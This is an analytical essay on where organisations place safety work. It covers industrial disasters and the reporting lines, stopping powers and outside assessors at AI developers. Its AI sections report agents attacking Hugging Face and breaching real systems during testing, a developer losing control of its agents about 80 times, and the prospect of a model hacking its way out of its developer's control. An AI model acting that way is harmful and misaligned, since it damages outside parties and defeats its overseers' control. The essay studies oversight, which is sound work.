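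The Oil Spill Commission found that decisions on the rig at the Macondo well were too compartmentalised. People often made critical choices without understanding how much the safety of the well depended on those choices, or how they combined. They also worked for different companies. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton supplied the cement. According to *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (McCoy, 2011), the commission blamed "a failure of management" at all three.

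Spillovers are harder to internalise between contractors than between divisions of one firm, because no manager has authority over all the firms involved. Halliburton had also cemented a well off Australia that blew out before Macondo, but the official inquiry declined to criticise the company, because the well's operator had not required or expected it to do more than follow instructions. BP could have written stricter contracts at Macondo, but regrouping its own managers would not have changed what Halliburton's or Transocean's managers gained from taking care.

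In September 2010, BP announced a central Safety and Operational Risk function. The new unit had its own staff inside operating businesses and the authority to intervene in their technical work. This combined central reporting with local knowledge, much like the safety engineers described earlier who sit in product teams but answer to a central unit.

BP had no comparable disaster in the following decade, but such accidents are so rare that this is only weak evidence that the new function worked. Smaller accidents continued, and in 2022 a fire killed two workers at the Toledo refinery, one of the five that the Baker panel had studied.

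### NASA's safety staff and who paid them

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had struck the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

NASA headquarters set safety policy, while individual programmes decided how to carry it out. The agency's space centres had safety departments outside the shuttle programme, but the programme bought those departments' services and so controlled how much checking they did. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. In a review before each launch, he was expected to independently assess his own activities.

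The programme also controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and any waivers of them. Its manager was therefore in much the same position as a product head who runs safety herself. NASA had some of the separate reporting lines that Hopkins recommends, but a safety department funded by a programme may hesitate to criticise it.

During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged area. Programme managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence that could have shown it. The board found that safety staff in the relevant meetings were "largely silent".

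Earlier reviews had identified the same weakness. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the Rogers Commission called for a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created an office but did not give it that authority or independent funding for its agency-wide work. In 1990, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending, warned that safety offices at NASA's centres depended on the activities they were meant to oversee. A task force in 2002 found that NASA still had no truly independent safety function able to stop a critical part of a mission.

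The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority that alone could waive technical standards and would also verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

The board drew partly on the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, where responsibility for safety lies with the people who own the technical requirements, not with a separate safety office that only oversees their work. Unlike simply adding a central safety unit, this gives engineers who understand the design both the authority to set limits and the responsibility for keeping to them.

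NASA first gave this authority to individual engineers called warrant holders and paid for their work from a separate fund. In Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005), the chairman of the shuttle's mission management team praised their "serious independent engineering evaluation", although others complained about the time it took. After the shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, the agency, under a new administrator, began moving the authority into the existing engineering departments at its centres. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe an arrangement that kept these engineers' reporting lines and funding separate from the projects they checked.

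The warrant holders still had this authority during the July 2005 flight, the first since Columbia. The shuttle again lost a large piece of foam, this time from another part of the fuel tank. The foam did not hit the shuttle, but NASA paused further flights. An independent authority with the power to insist on better risk analysis could not make up for what engineers still did not know about the foam.

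Money is the main rival explanation. Warwick reports the board's finding that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. NASA had also handed much of the safety work to a contractor and was under pressure to meet launch dates for the International Space Station. These pressures may have mattered more than the reporting lines, though an independent safety budget would have partly protected the agency from them.

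### Boeing's engineers and the door plug

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. At the time, Boeing's engineers worked under the heads of separate business units such as Commercial Airplanes, as the company confirmed to FlightGlobal. In September 2019, after a five-month review, Boeing published its board's recommendation that engineers throughout the firm report to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive (Boeing, 2019).

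Five days later, Boeing (2019) announced a Product and Services Safety organisation to bring together safety work from several units. Its head would report to both a board committee and the chief engineer. The board also wanted this organisation to oversee the employees who certify Boeing's aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Together, the changes moved Boeing's engineering and safety work much closer to a functional structure.

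The board expected the change to result in "an even greater emphasis on safety", according to AirlineRatings' *Boeing to re-evaluate flight deck design and operations after MAX crashes*. The board did not say in its published recommendations how far the old reporting lines had contributed to the crashes, so the recommendations are weaker evidence about causes than the Columbia report.

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and that the aircraft had left the factory without the bolts meant to hold the plug in place. They blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory staff.

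This accident is limited evidence about the 2019 change, because that change altered engineers' reporting lines and the door plug failed because of manufacturing mistakes. Boeing had also lost experienced workers during the pandemic, and it relied on an outside supplier for the fuselage. The accident does show that a firm can centralise one function that affects safety and leave serious weaknesses in another.

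A panel of outside experts provides better evidence about the new structure. Congress ordered its review in 2020, and AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing's Safety Journey’* notes that it was under way before the door plug came off. Koenig (2024) summarised the main criticisms in the panel's February 2024 report. Senior managers and other employees had very different views of safety at Boeing, and employees who checked aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation. Safety training and procedures also kept changing, which confused staff.

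The experts thought the new reporting lines for certification staff had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. FLYING's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* describes employees' fears that reporting a problem could affect their salary or their place in the ranking used for furloughs. Hopkins's case for separate reporting lines depends on who controls an engineer's pay and career. Boeing seems to have changed the formal lines more completely than it changed that control, or at least its staff believed so.

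The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 for Boeing alone, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepts all of them. The recommendations for the regulator are a reminder that Boeing's structure was only one of the safeguards.

### Misconduct at Wells Fargo

The Wells Fargo case involved financial harm to customers rather than physical safety. Between 2011 and 2016, the American bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for improper sales practices, including opening accounts customers had not requested. Its independent directors published the results of their own inquiry in April 2017.

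The abuses took place in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. The division had its own risk staff, whose leader reported mainly to the division's head. The directors concluded that the bank's decentralised structure gave the division's leaders too much autonomy and that central departments deferred to them. Central staff also tended to handle complaints and dismissals as separate cases, so they were slow to recognise a wider problem.

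But the directors identified the root cause as the Community Bank's sales culture and its system for managing performance. Managers set aggressive targets and pressed staff hard to meet them. Mechanics' pay at Sears created a similar problem. A central risk department might have noticed the abuses sooner, but the sales targets would still have encouraged them.

The bank abolished its sales goals for branch staff and brought more of its risk and personnel staff under central control. It also replaced its chief executive and cancelled or took back more than $180 million of executives' pay. As later inquiries spread, the bank admitted that it had improperly charged some car loan and mortgage customers. A stronger risk department should find more of the existing misconduct, so these admissions do not necessarily mean that central control was failing.

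In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, citing widespread consumer abuses and poor risk management. The limit applied to the whole company until June 2025, so divisions that had nothing to do with the branches also lost opportunities.

### Toyota's functional silos

In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of vehicles because their accelerator pedals could stick or catch on floor mats. It then appointed an advisory panel for North America, chaired by Rodney Slater, a former US transport secretary. In May 2011, the panel criticised Toyota's North American structure, which was close to a functional one. Sales, engineering and manufacturing each reported separately to Japan, and no executive on the continent was in charge of all three.

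The panel concluded that these silos made it harder to share information and that Toyota had centralised too many decisions in Japan, which slowed its response to complaints from American drivers and regulators. It recommended giving North America more authority under one chief executive. The older argument for product divisions is also partly that they speed up decisions.

However, the panel also criticised Toyota for treating safety as part of quality, which made it less clear who was responsible for safety. Toyota therefore had powerful functional departments but no clearly separate one for safety. The case is evidence against slow central decisions and poor communication between functions, but weaker evidence of what a strong head of safety would have achieved.

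In 2016, Toyota reorganised most of its vehicle business into product-based companies, including ones for compact cars, mid-size vehicles, commercial vehicles and Lexus. It mainly wanted to make decisions faster by reducing the work of coordination between functions. The change came roughly six years after the recalls, and Toyota did not present it mainly as a safety measure.

Later events do not clearly support either structure. In 2024, Toyota admitted to irregularities in certification tests of several models, conducted both before and after the reorganisation. Rapid growth may also have contributed to the original recalls. Akio Toyoda, the company's president, told Congress in 2010 that Toyota might have grown too quickly to develop its people and organisation.

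### Why disasters can mislead

Inquiries usually examine only organisations that have had a disaster. Suppose 80 firms have product divisions, 20 have functional departments, and each firm has a 5% chance of a disaster over ten years. Structure does not affect safety in this example, but four of the five expected disasters are in firms with divisions. Someone who read only the inquiries might conclude that divisions are dangerous. Large firms with many products often have divisions, so the real cases could mislead readers in the same way.

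Reports written after an accident also make the critical hazard look easier to identify than it was. After Columbia, everyone knew that foam was the hazard that mattered. NASA's list of critical items before the accident contained 4,222 in the most serious category, and the agency had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. An independent authority might have recognised the danger from foam, but it would have had to pick it out from thousands of other risks.

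A criticism is more convincing if someone made it before the accident. The warnings about NASA's safety funding in 1990 and its lack of an independent safety function in 2002 were both made beforehand. The expert review of Boeing only partly meets this standard, because it was under way when the door plug came off but the panel published its report afterwards. These warnings don't show that a different structure would have prevented the accidents, and similar warnings may exist about organisations that never had an accident.

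The reforms are also hard to judge because organisations rarely change only their structure after a disaster. Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005) lists several changes NASA made after Columbia, including broader emergency training for mission managers and a system for sharing photographs of critical parts. BP announced a pay review at the same time as its central safety function, and also split its exploration and production business into three functional divisions. The table shows why a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of structure in any of the five cases.

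| Organisation | Change in structure | Other changes around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| BP, from 2010 | Central safety function and functional divisions for exploration and production | New chief executive, review of pay and stricter federal drilling rules |
| NASA, from 2003 | Independent technical authority | Changes to the fuel tank, better imaging, more training and more control by headquarters |
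| Boeing, from 2019 | Engineers under the chief engineer and a central safety organisation | New chief executive, 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX in the United States and the pandemic |
| Wells Fargo, from 2016 | More central control of risk and personnel | End of branch sales goals, new chief executive and a limit on the bank's growth |
| Toyota, from 2016 | Product-based companies | New models, and the continuing effects of earlier changes to quality control and regional management |

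### What the statistics can show

The Columbia board supported its recommendations with launch failure rates. The Aerospace Corporation, an independent non-profit, checks whether rockets for the US Air Force are ready to launch. The board reported that 2.9% of launches with this kind of check failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches.

The difference is large, but it does not measure the effect of independent checking alone, because the comparison does not adjust for the type or age of the rockets or for how much each customer spent on reliability. The board's text also does not give the number of launches, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap might be due to chance. The board's source was a briefing to an Aerospace Corporation forum, and the corporation had an interest in showing that its work was valuable.

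The Navy's record is impressive too, with more than 5,500 reactor-years and no reactor accident. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,800 reactor-years. But the Navy also trained its staff intensively and kept its director in office for at least eight years, and these practices could explain part of its success.

NASA's later safety record is weak evidence of whether its reforms worked. The agency flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia without losing a crew, whereas it had previously lost two shuttles in 113 flights. At the old rate, the chance of 22 flights without a loss was about 68%. Halving the risk would have raised that chance only to about 82%.

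Studies with larger samples measure outcomes other than accidents. Jin and Leslie's work on restaurant hygiene compared franchises with company-owned restaurants, not functional departments with product divisions. In banking, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it.

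The banking study is the most relevant of these to a separate safety unit with real authority. Its score included the chief risk officer's rank and pay relative to other executives, so it measured more than the formal reporting line. Cautious boards might also both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, which is hard to rule out even after adjusting for other differences between banks. The study looked at financial risk, and firms may find it easier to reward a strong risk department when losses appear in the accounts.

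None of these studies or comparisons isolates the effect of structure on serious accidents, and doing so directly would take a very large sample. If each refinery had a 2% annual risk of a disaster under one structure and a 1% risk under the other, researchers would need about 2,300 refinery-years under each structure to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That means observing 230 refineries of each kind for ten years, and the United States has only about 130 refineries in total.

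Near misses are common enough to be studied with a smaller sample, but a change in structure can also affect how often people report them. The Baker panel thought BP's system probably led to underreporting. If a new head of safety persuades refinery workers that they can report problems without punishment, recorded near misses may rise even as the refinery becomes safer.

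## Where AI developers have put their safety work

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work at least four times since May 2024, leaving little time to see how well any one arrangement works. Other developers have also moved safety staff between central teams and product groups. Their published policies usually cover who approves a new model, but press reports are often the only source on who reports to whom.

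### OpenAI's separate safety teams

At the end of 2023, OpenAI divided its safety work by type of risk. According to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, the Safety Systems team tried to prevent misuse of existing models and products, while the Superalignment team worked on safety standards for future models far more capable than people. Daily Maverick (2024) reported that a third team, Preparedness, had started work on catastrophic risks in October 2023.

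In a draft policy from December 2023, OpenAI asked its Preparedness team to collect recommendations from the other safety teams and report to a new Safety Advisory Group, whose members came from across the company. Each safety team covered a kind of risk rather than a product, so the structure was closer to functional than to product-based, although it had several safety departments instead of one.

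OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Jan Leike, its co-lead, said as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes him and cites a Fortune report that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

In October 2024, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people), resigned. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* reports that the company absorbed his team into other teams.

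OpenAI next disbanded its Mission Alignment team, in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Platformer describes a group that promoted the company's mission, and OpenAI still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, that summer, which suggests that its alignment research continued. Some coverage treated the change as the end of that research. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, for example, calls Achiam the former head of the Alignment team. The change probably made little difference to how OpenAI tested its models.

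### Safety moves into research

The July 2026 reorganisation was larger. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which Chen said that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, so coordinating safety had become harder than ever. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports his statement that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is the familiar argument for involving safety engineers before a design is fixed.

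Critics thought the safety teams had lost independence. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, an article in the little-known newsletter aidatumpoint, points out that Glaese reports to Chen, so the executive in charge of research now oversees safety. Hopkins's argument against having safety staff report to the people whose work they check applies here too.

It is less clear how much independence the teams had before July. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the move as the second in less than two years to put safety under a research lead. Either OpenAI had separated safety from research again between the two moves, or the teams were already under a research executive.

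The company's other changes that month also affect the safety teams' reach. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took charge of the ChatGPT product business. In November, OpenAI divided its robotics team in the same way, giving research to Chen and applied work to Brockman, according to Ryan in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. OpenAI's top level is therefore organised largely by function, and safety belongs to research.

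That puts the safety teams close to training-level work, where the spillovers between products are probably largest, but further from product-level safeguards. A safety engineer under Glaese who wants to change a ChatGPT feature has to persuade people who answer to Brockman, and if they refuse, the dispute may have to go to the chief executive.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Engadget corrected its story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

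Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two accounts agree that senior staff now have separate responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI says these leaders, and another for AI self-improvement, all report to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a group without its own head is still a team. Constantin worried in the original article that no single team now had a view of all the risks. Jain's role partly addresses this, since she oversees every risk area, but she also runs the rest of safety systems. Scandinaro's job had been to consider severe risks together. Two leaders could now both overlook a danger that combines their areas, such as a model that uses hacking skills to escape its developer's control, unless Jain notices it.

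OpenAI was losing experienced people at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Some of the effects critics attribute to the new structure may come from these departures instead.

### Who can stop an OpenAI model?

The safety teams do not have the final say on launches. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can advise approving a launch, or ask for more tests or stronger protections.

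The framework also prohibits OpenAI from releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Models with "Critical" capability need safeguards during development too. But leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the advisory group has less power than these rules might suggest.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has a stronger power. Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that it became an independent oversight committee in September 2024 and can delay launches. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and covers safety and security practices across OpenAI. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, is joining it. The committee is outside the management line from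 Jain to Chen, but it probably depends on that line for much of its information.

A power to delay launches could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the models involved were still in testing. OpenAI seems to have recognised this problem. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its safety framework, introducing safeguards earlier in development and adding more monitoring. OpenAI said these changes were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the attack.

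### Why David Robinson left

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, and press reports disagree about what his job had been. Kommersant calls him the head of safety. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* says he became leader of the Safety Systems team in 2024, but Heidecke held that post from 2024 until July 2026, and Jain followed him. Robinson described a narrower role in an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, writing that he had led the writing of the safety reports published with each major launch. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian article based on Business Insider's reporting, adds that he oversaw the Preparedness Framework.

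He blamed OpenAI's pace and culture. He thought the company rushed from launch to launch without enough care, and relied on "unimpeded optimism" that it could solve problems as they arose. He could have stayed to argue for changes, but he and his colleagues were so busy with current projects that they had little time for anything fundamental. He concluded that AI companies also need outside pressure.

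OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary.

Robinson's account matters for the dispute over Chen's reorganisation because early involvement in a project helps only if safety staff have time to study it. If release cycles keep getting shorter, moving the same people closer to research may give them more decisions to review without more time for each. But Robinson is one witness, and people who leave a company are more likely than those who stay to think it is going wrong.

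### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has given one named person formal authority over its safety policy. Under the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (since revised), a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, and checks that the policy has enough resources. The officer also receives reports of violations and must tell the board about serious ones. The chief executive and the officer together decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

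Formally, the officer has more authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group because he approves decisions instead of only advising on them. But in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Like OpenAI after July 2026, Anthropic combined safety authority with a senior research role. Kaplan would have understood the models well, but he also had reasons to want them finished.

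In August 2026, around the time it paused some of its higher-risk training, Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers. Transferring staff can strengthen safety work without changing who approves a launch.

### Central and embedded teams at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Google DeepMind formed a central AI Safety and Alignment organisation in February 2024. Some of its teams studied the risks of future, more general systems, while others built safeguards into the Gemini models that Google's products share. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model shows signs of a dangerous capability, a council reviews and approves the plan for dealing with it. The council may be the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, or a compliance council for the whole of Google.

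Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI sets rules for the whole company, and staff in the product divisions help their colleagues follow them. In early 2023, Microsoft kept this office but laid off a separate ethics and society team that had helped product designers apply the company's principles. This left fewer people to work out what the central rules meant for a particular product. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives executive officers, or people they appoint, the final decision on deploying the company's most capable models.

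Meta moved its safety work furthest towards its products. In November 2023, it broke up its Responsible AI team and sent most of the members to the group that builds generative AI products. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) leaves decisions about the most capable models to senior decision-makers. Meta's safety staff may therefore work close to the products while these decision-makers keep the power to stop a model. These documents date from 2023 to 2025, and AI companies reorganise often, so the documents show the range of possible structures more reliably than each firm's current one.

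### What outsiders ask of a developer's structure

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed outside demands. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to define who oversees severe risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who independently checks that it is adequate. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The computing power requirement would have addressed the complaint about Superalignment.

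The code, which Meta declined to sign, also calls for suitable incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking. It does not specify whether a head of safety should report to research, to a product group or to the chief executive. OpenAI could satisfy this part of the code with either its old or its new structure, as long as it assigned the responsibilities clearly.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets the European code and a California law on frontier AI. According to its section on the allocation of responsibility, the company records why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, drawing on advice from the Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts. A written justification makes it harder for leaders to ignore advice without explaining why. However, the framework applies mainly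 to models OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

American demands on AI developers' structure have come mostly through agreements. According to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an article in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks that relays a Politico report, Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required, among other things, an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

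On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI already had a board committee, so the outside checks were probably the larger change there.

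### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested any of the allegations. The suit names both OpenAI Group, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board committee oversees safety.

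Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was therefore foreseeable. He blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety and accountability (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public or redacted material.

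California claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled consumers about how safely it tested its models. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that Bonta wants a court to order the company to develop and test its models safely and to pay for its violations. He also wants it to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

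These demands concern what OpenAI does more than how it is organised. If Bonta wins, OpenAI's leaders will have a stronger financial reason to listen to their safety staff, whoever those staff report to.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Anthropic also found that its models had breached real systems during tests, which gives this claim some support. The two developers have different formal arrangements but had similar incidents, which suggests that OpenAI's structure is not the whole explanation. The similarity does not show that either company took enough care.

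### Embedded assessors

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations whose staff would become "embedded assessors". Outside groups had tested its models before release since GPT-4, as OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes. The new assessors can also examine training and internal use, which tests of finished models mostly miss. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

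The table draws on OpenAI's and the assessors' terms, many of which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether training encouraged models to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with restrictions on using what employees tell them |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
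| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first, and no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive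 with them.

Thezvi welcomes the programme as a first step and considers the assessors credible. Thezvi's most serious objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI also agrees the scope of each assessment in advance, much as NASA's shuttle programme decided how much safety checking to buy.

Apollo has some protection against this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

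Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside assessors. Before the programme began, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Thezvi argues that the dismissals could discourage others from talking, whether or not OpenAI was justified. Balesni wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more.

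OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

### Reporting lines and stopping power compared

The table leaves out the assessors because they can criticise a model but cannot stop it. The dates show how recent the information on each company is.

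| Company | Reporting line | Stopping power | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | Head of safety reports to the vice-president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides, and a board committee can delay launches | Models shared by all products, with safeguards during development for the most dangerous |
| Anthropic (2024) | Responsible Scaling Officer was also chief science officer | Officer and chief executive decide together | Training and deployment of models that could cause catastrophic harm |
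| Google DeepMind (2024–2025) | Central safety organisation inside the AI developer | Councils approve plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities | Long-term research and safeguards for Gemini |
| Microsoft (2023–2025) | Central office sets rules, and staff in product divisions help apply them | Executive officers or people they appoint | Company-wide rules, with extra checks for the most capable models |
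| Meta (2023–2025) | Most of the former central team joined the generative AI product group | Senior decision-makers | Safety work in the product group, with central decisions on the most capable models |

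## Do the results hold for AI developers?

Besanko and colleagues model a firm that knows roughly what each product earns, pays its managers based on those earnings and wants only profit. AI developers differ from this firm, and some of the differences change which structure does better. Much of the public detail about a developer's costs and pay comes from Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and other developers may be different.

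### Training-level and product-level work in the model

Suppose a developer builds a chat assistant and a coding agent on one model. The developer's training-level safety work includes teaching the model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Even if staff design this training for the coding agent, the assistant benefits almost as much, so let θ be 0.9. The developer's product-level work includes making the coding agent ask before it deletes files. That does little for the assistant, so let θ be 0.1. Both values are only illustrative.

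The table pairs each kind of safety work with features work that has no spillovers, using the earlier formulas and values (β = γ = 1, ξ = ρ = δ = 0 and rσ² = 2). Efforts are per product.

| Safety work | Surplus: product | Surplus: functional | Safety effort: product | Safety effort: functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-level, θ = 0.9 | 2.53 | 2.66 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Product-level, θ = 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

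Training-level work suits a functional head because each unit of it raises both products' profits by nearly the same amount. Both of her slopes therefore reward all of her work, and the owner can set each at 0.64 while giving the head of features only 0.33. A product head would need a slope of 0.63 on her own product and 0.41 on the other, and would still do less safety work than the functional head.

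When each product has its own safeguards, tying a functional head's pay to the assistant's profit gives her almost no reason to work on the coding agent. Her pay has to depend separately on each product's profit, so she bears the risk of both. The head of the coding agent needs pay that depends substantially on only that product's profit, which also rewards her work on features.

Assigning safeguards to the wrong head does more harm than misassigning training-level work. The owner loses more than a quarter of the surplus by giving safeguards to a functional head, and about 5% by giving training-level work to product heads.

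A real developer does both kinds of safety work and also builds features. The next table compares three ways to divide this work among managers. It assumes that any two of a manager's tasks compete to the same degree, δ, and that hiring a third manager costs nothing.

| Effort competition δ | Two product heads | One head for all safety, one for features | One head for training-level safety, two product heads for the rest |
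|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.60 | 3.74 | 3.43 |
| 0.05 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.87 | 2.79 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 2.06 | 1.87 | 2.35 |

If tasks don't compete for attention, a manager can take on more of them without extra burden, so the owner prefers that fewer people bear risk. If attention is even slightly scarce, the owner earns the most by splitting safety work by level.

### Products that share a model and its costs

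The product heads' advantage depends on whether the firm can measure each product's profit. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the same family of Claude models powers Anthropic's chatbot, its coding agent and Cowork, an agent for businesses. Most of the company's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each use of its models.

Computing power is AI developers' largest cost, and much of it is not tied to a single product. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). At most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. The company treats its computing power as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split.

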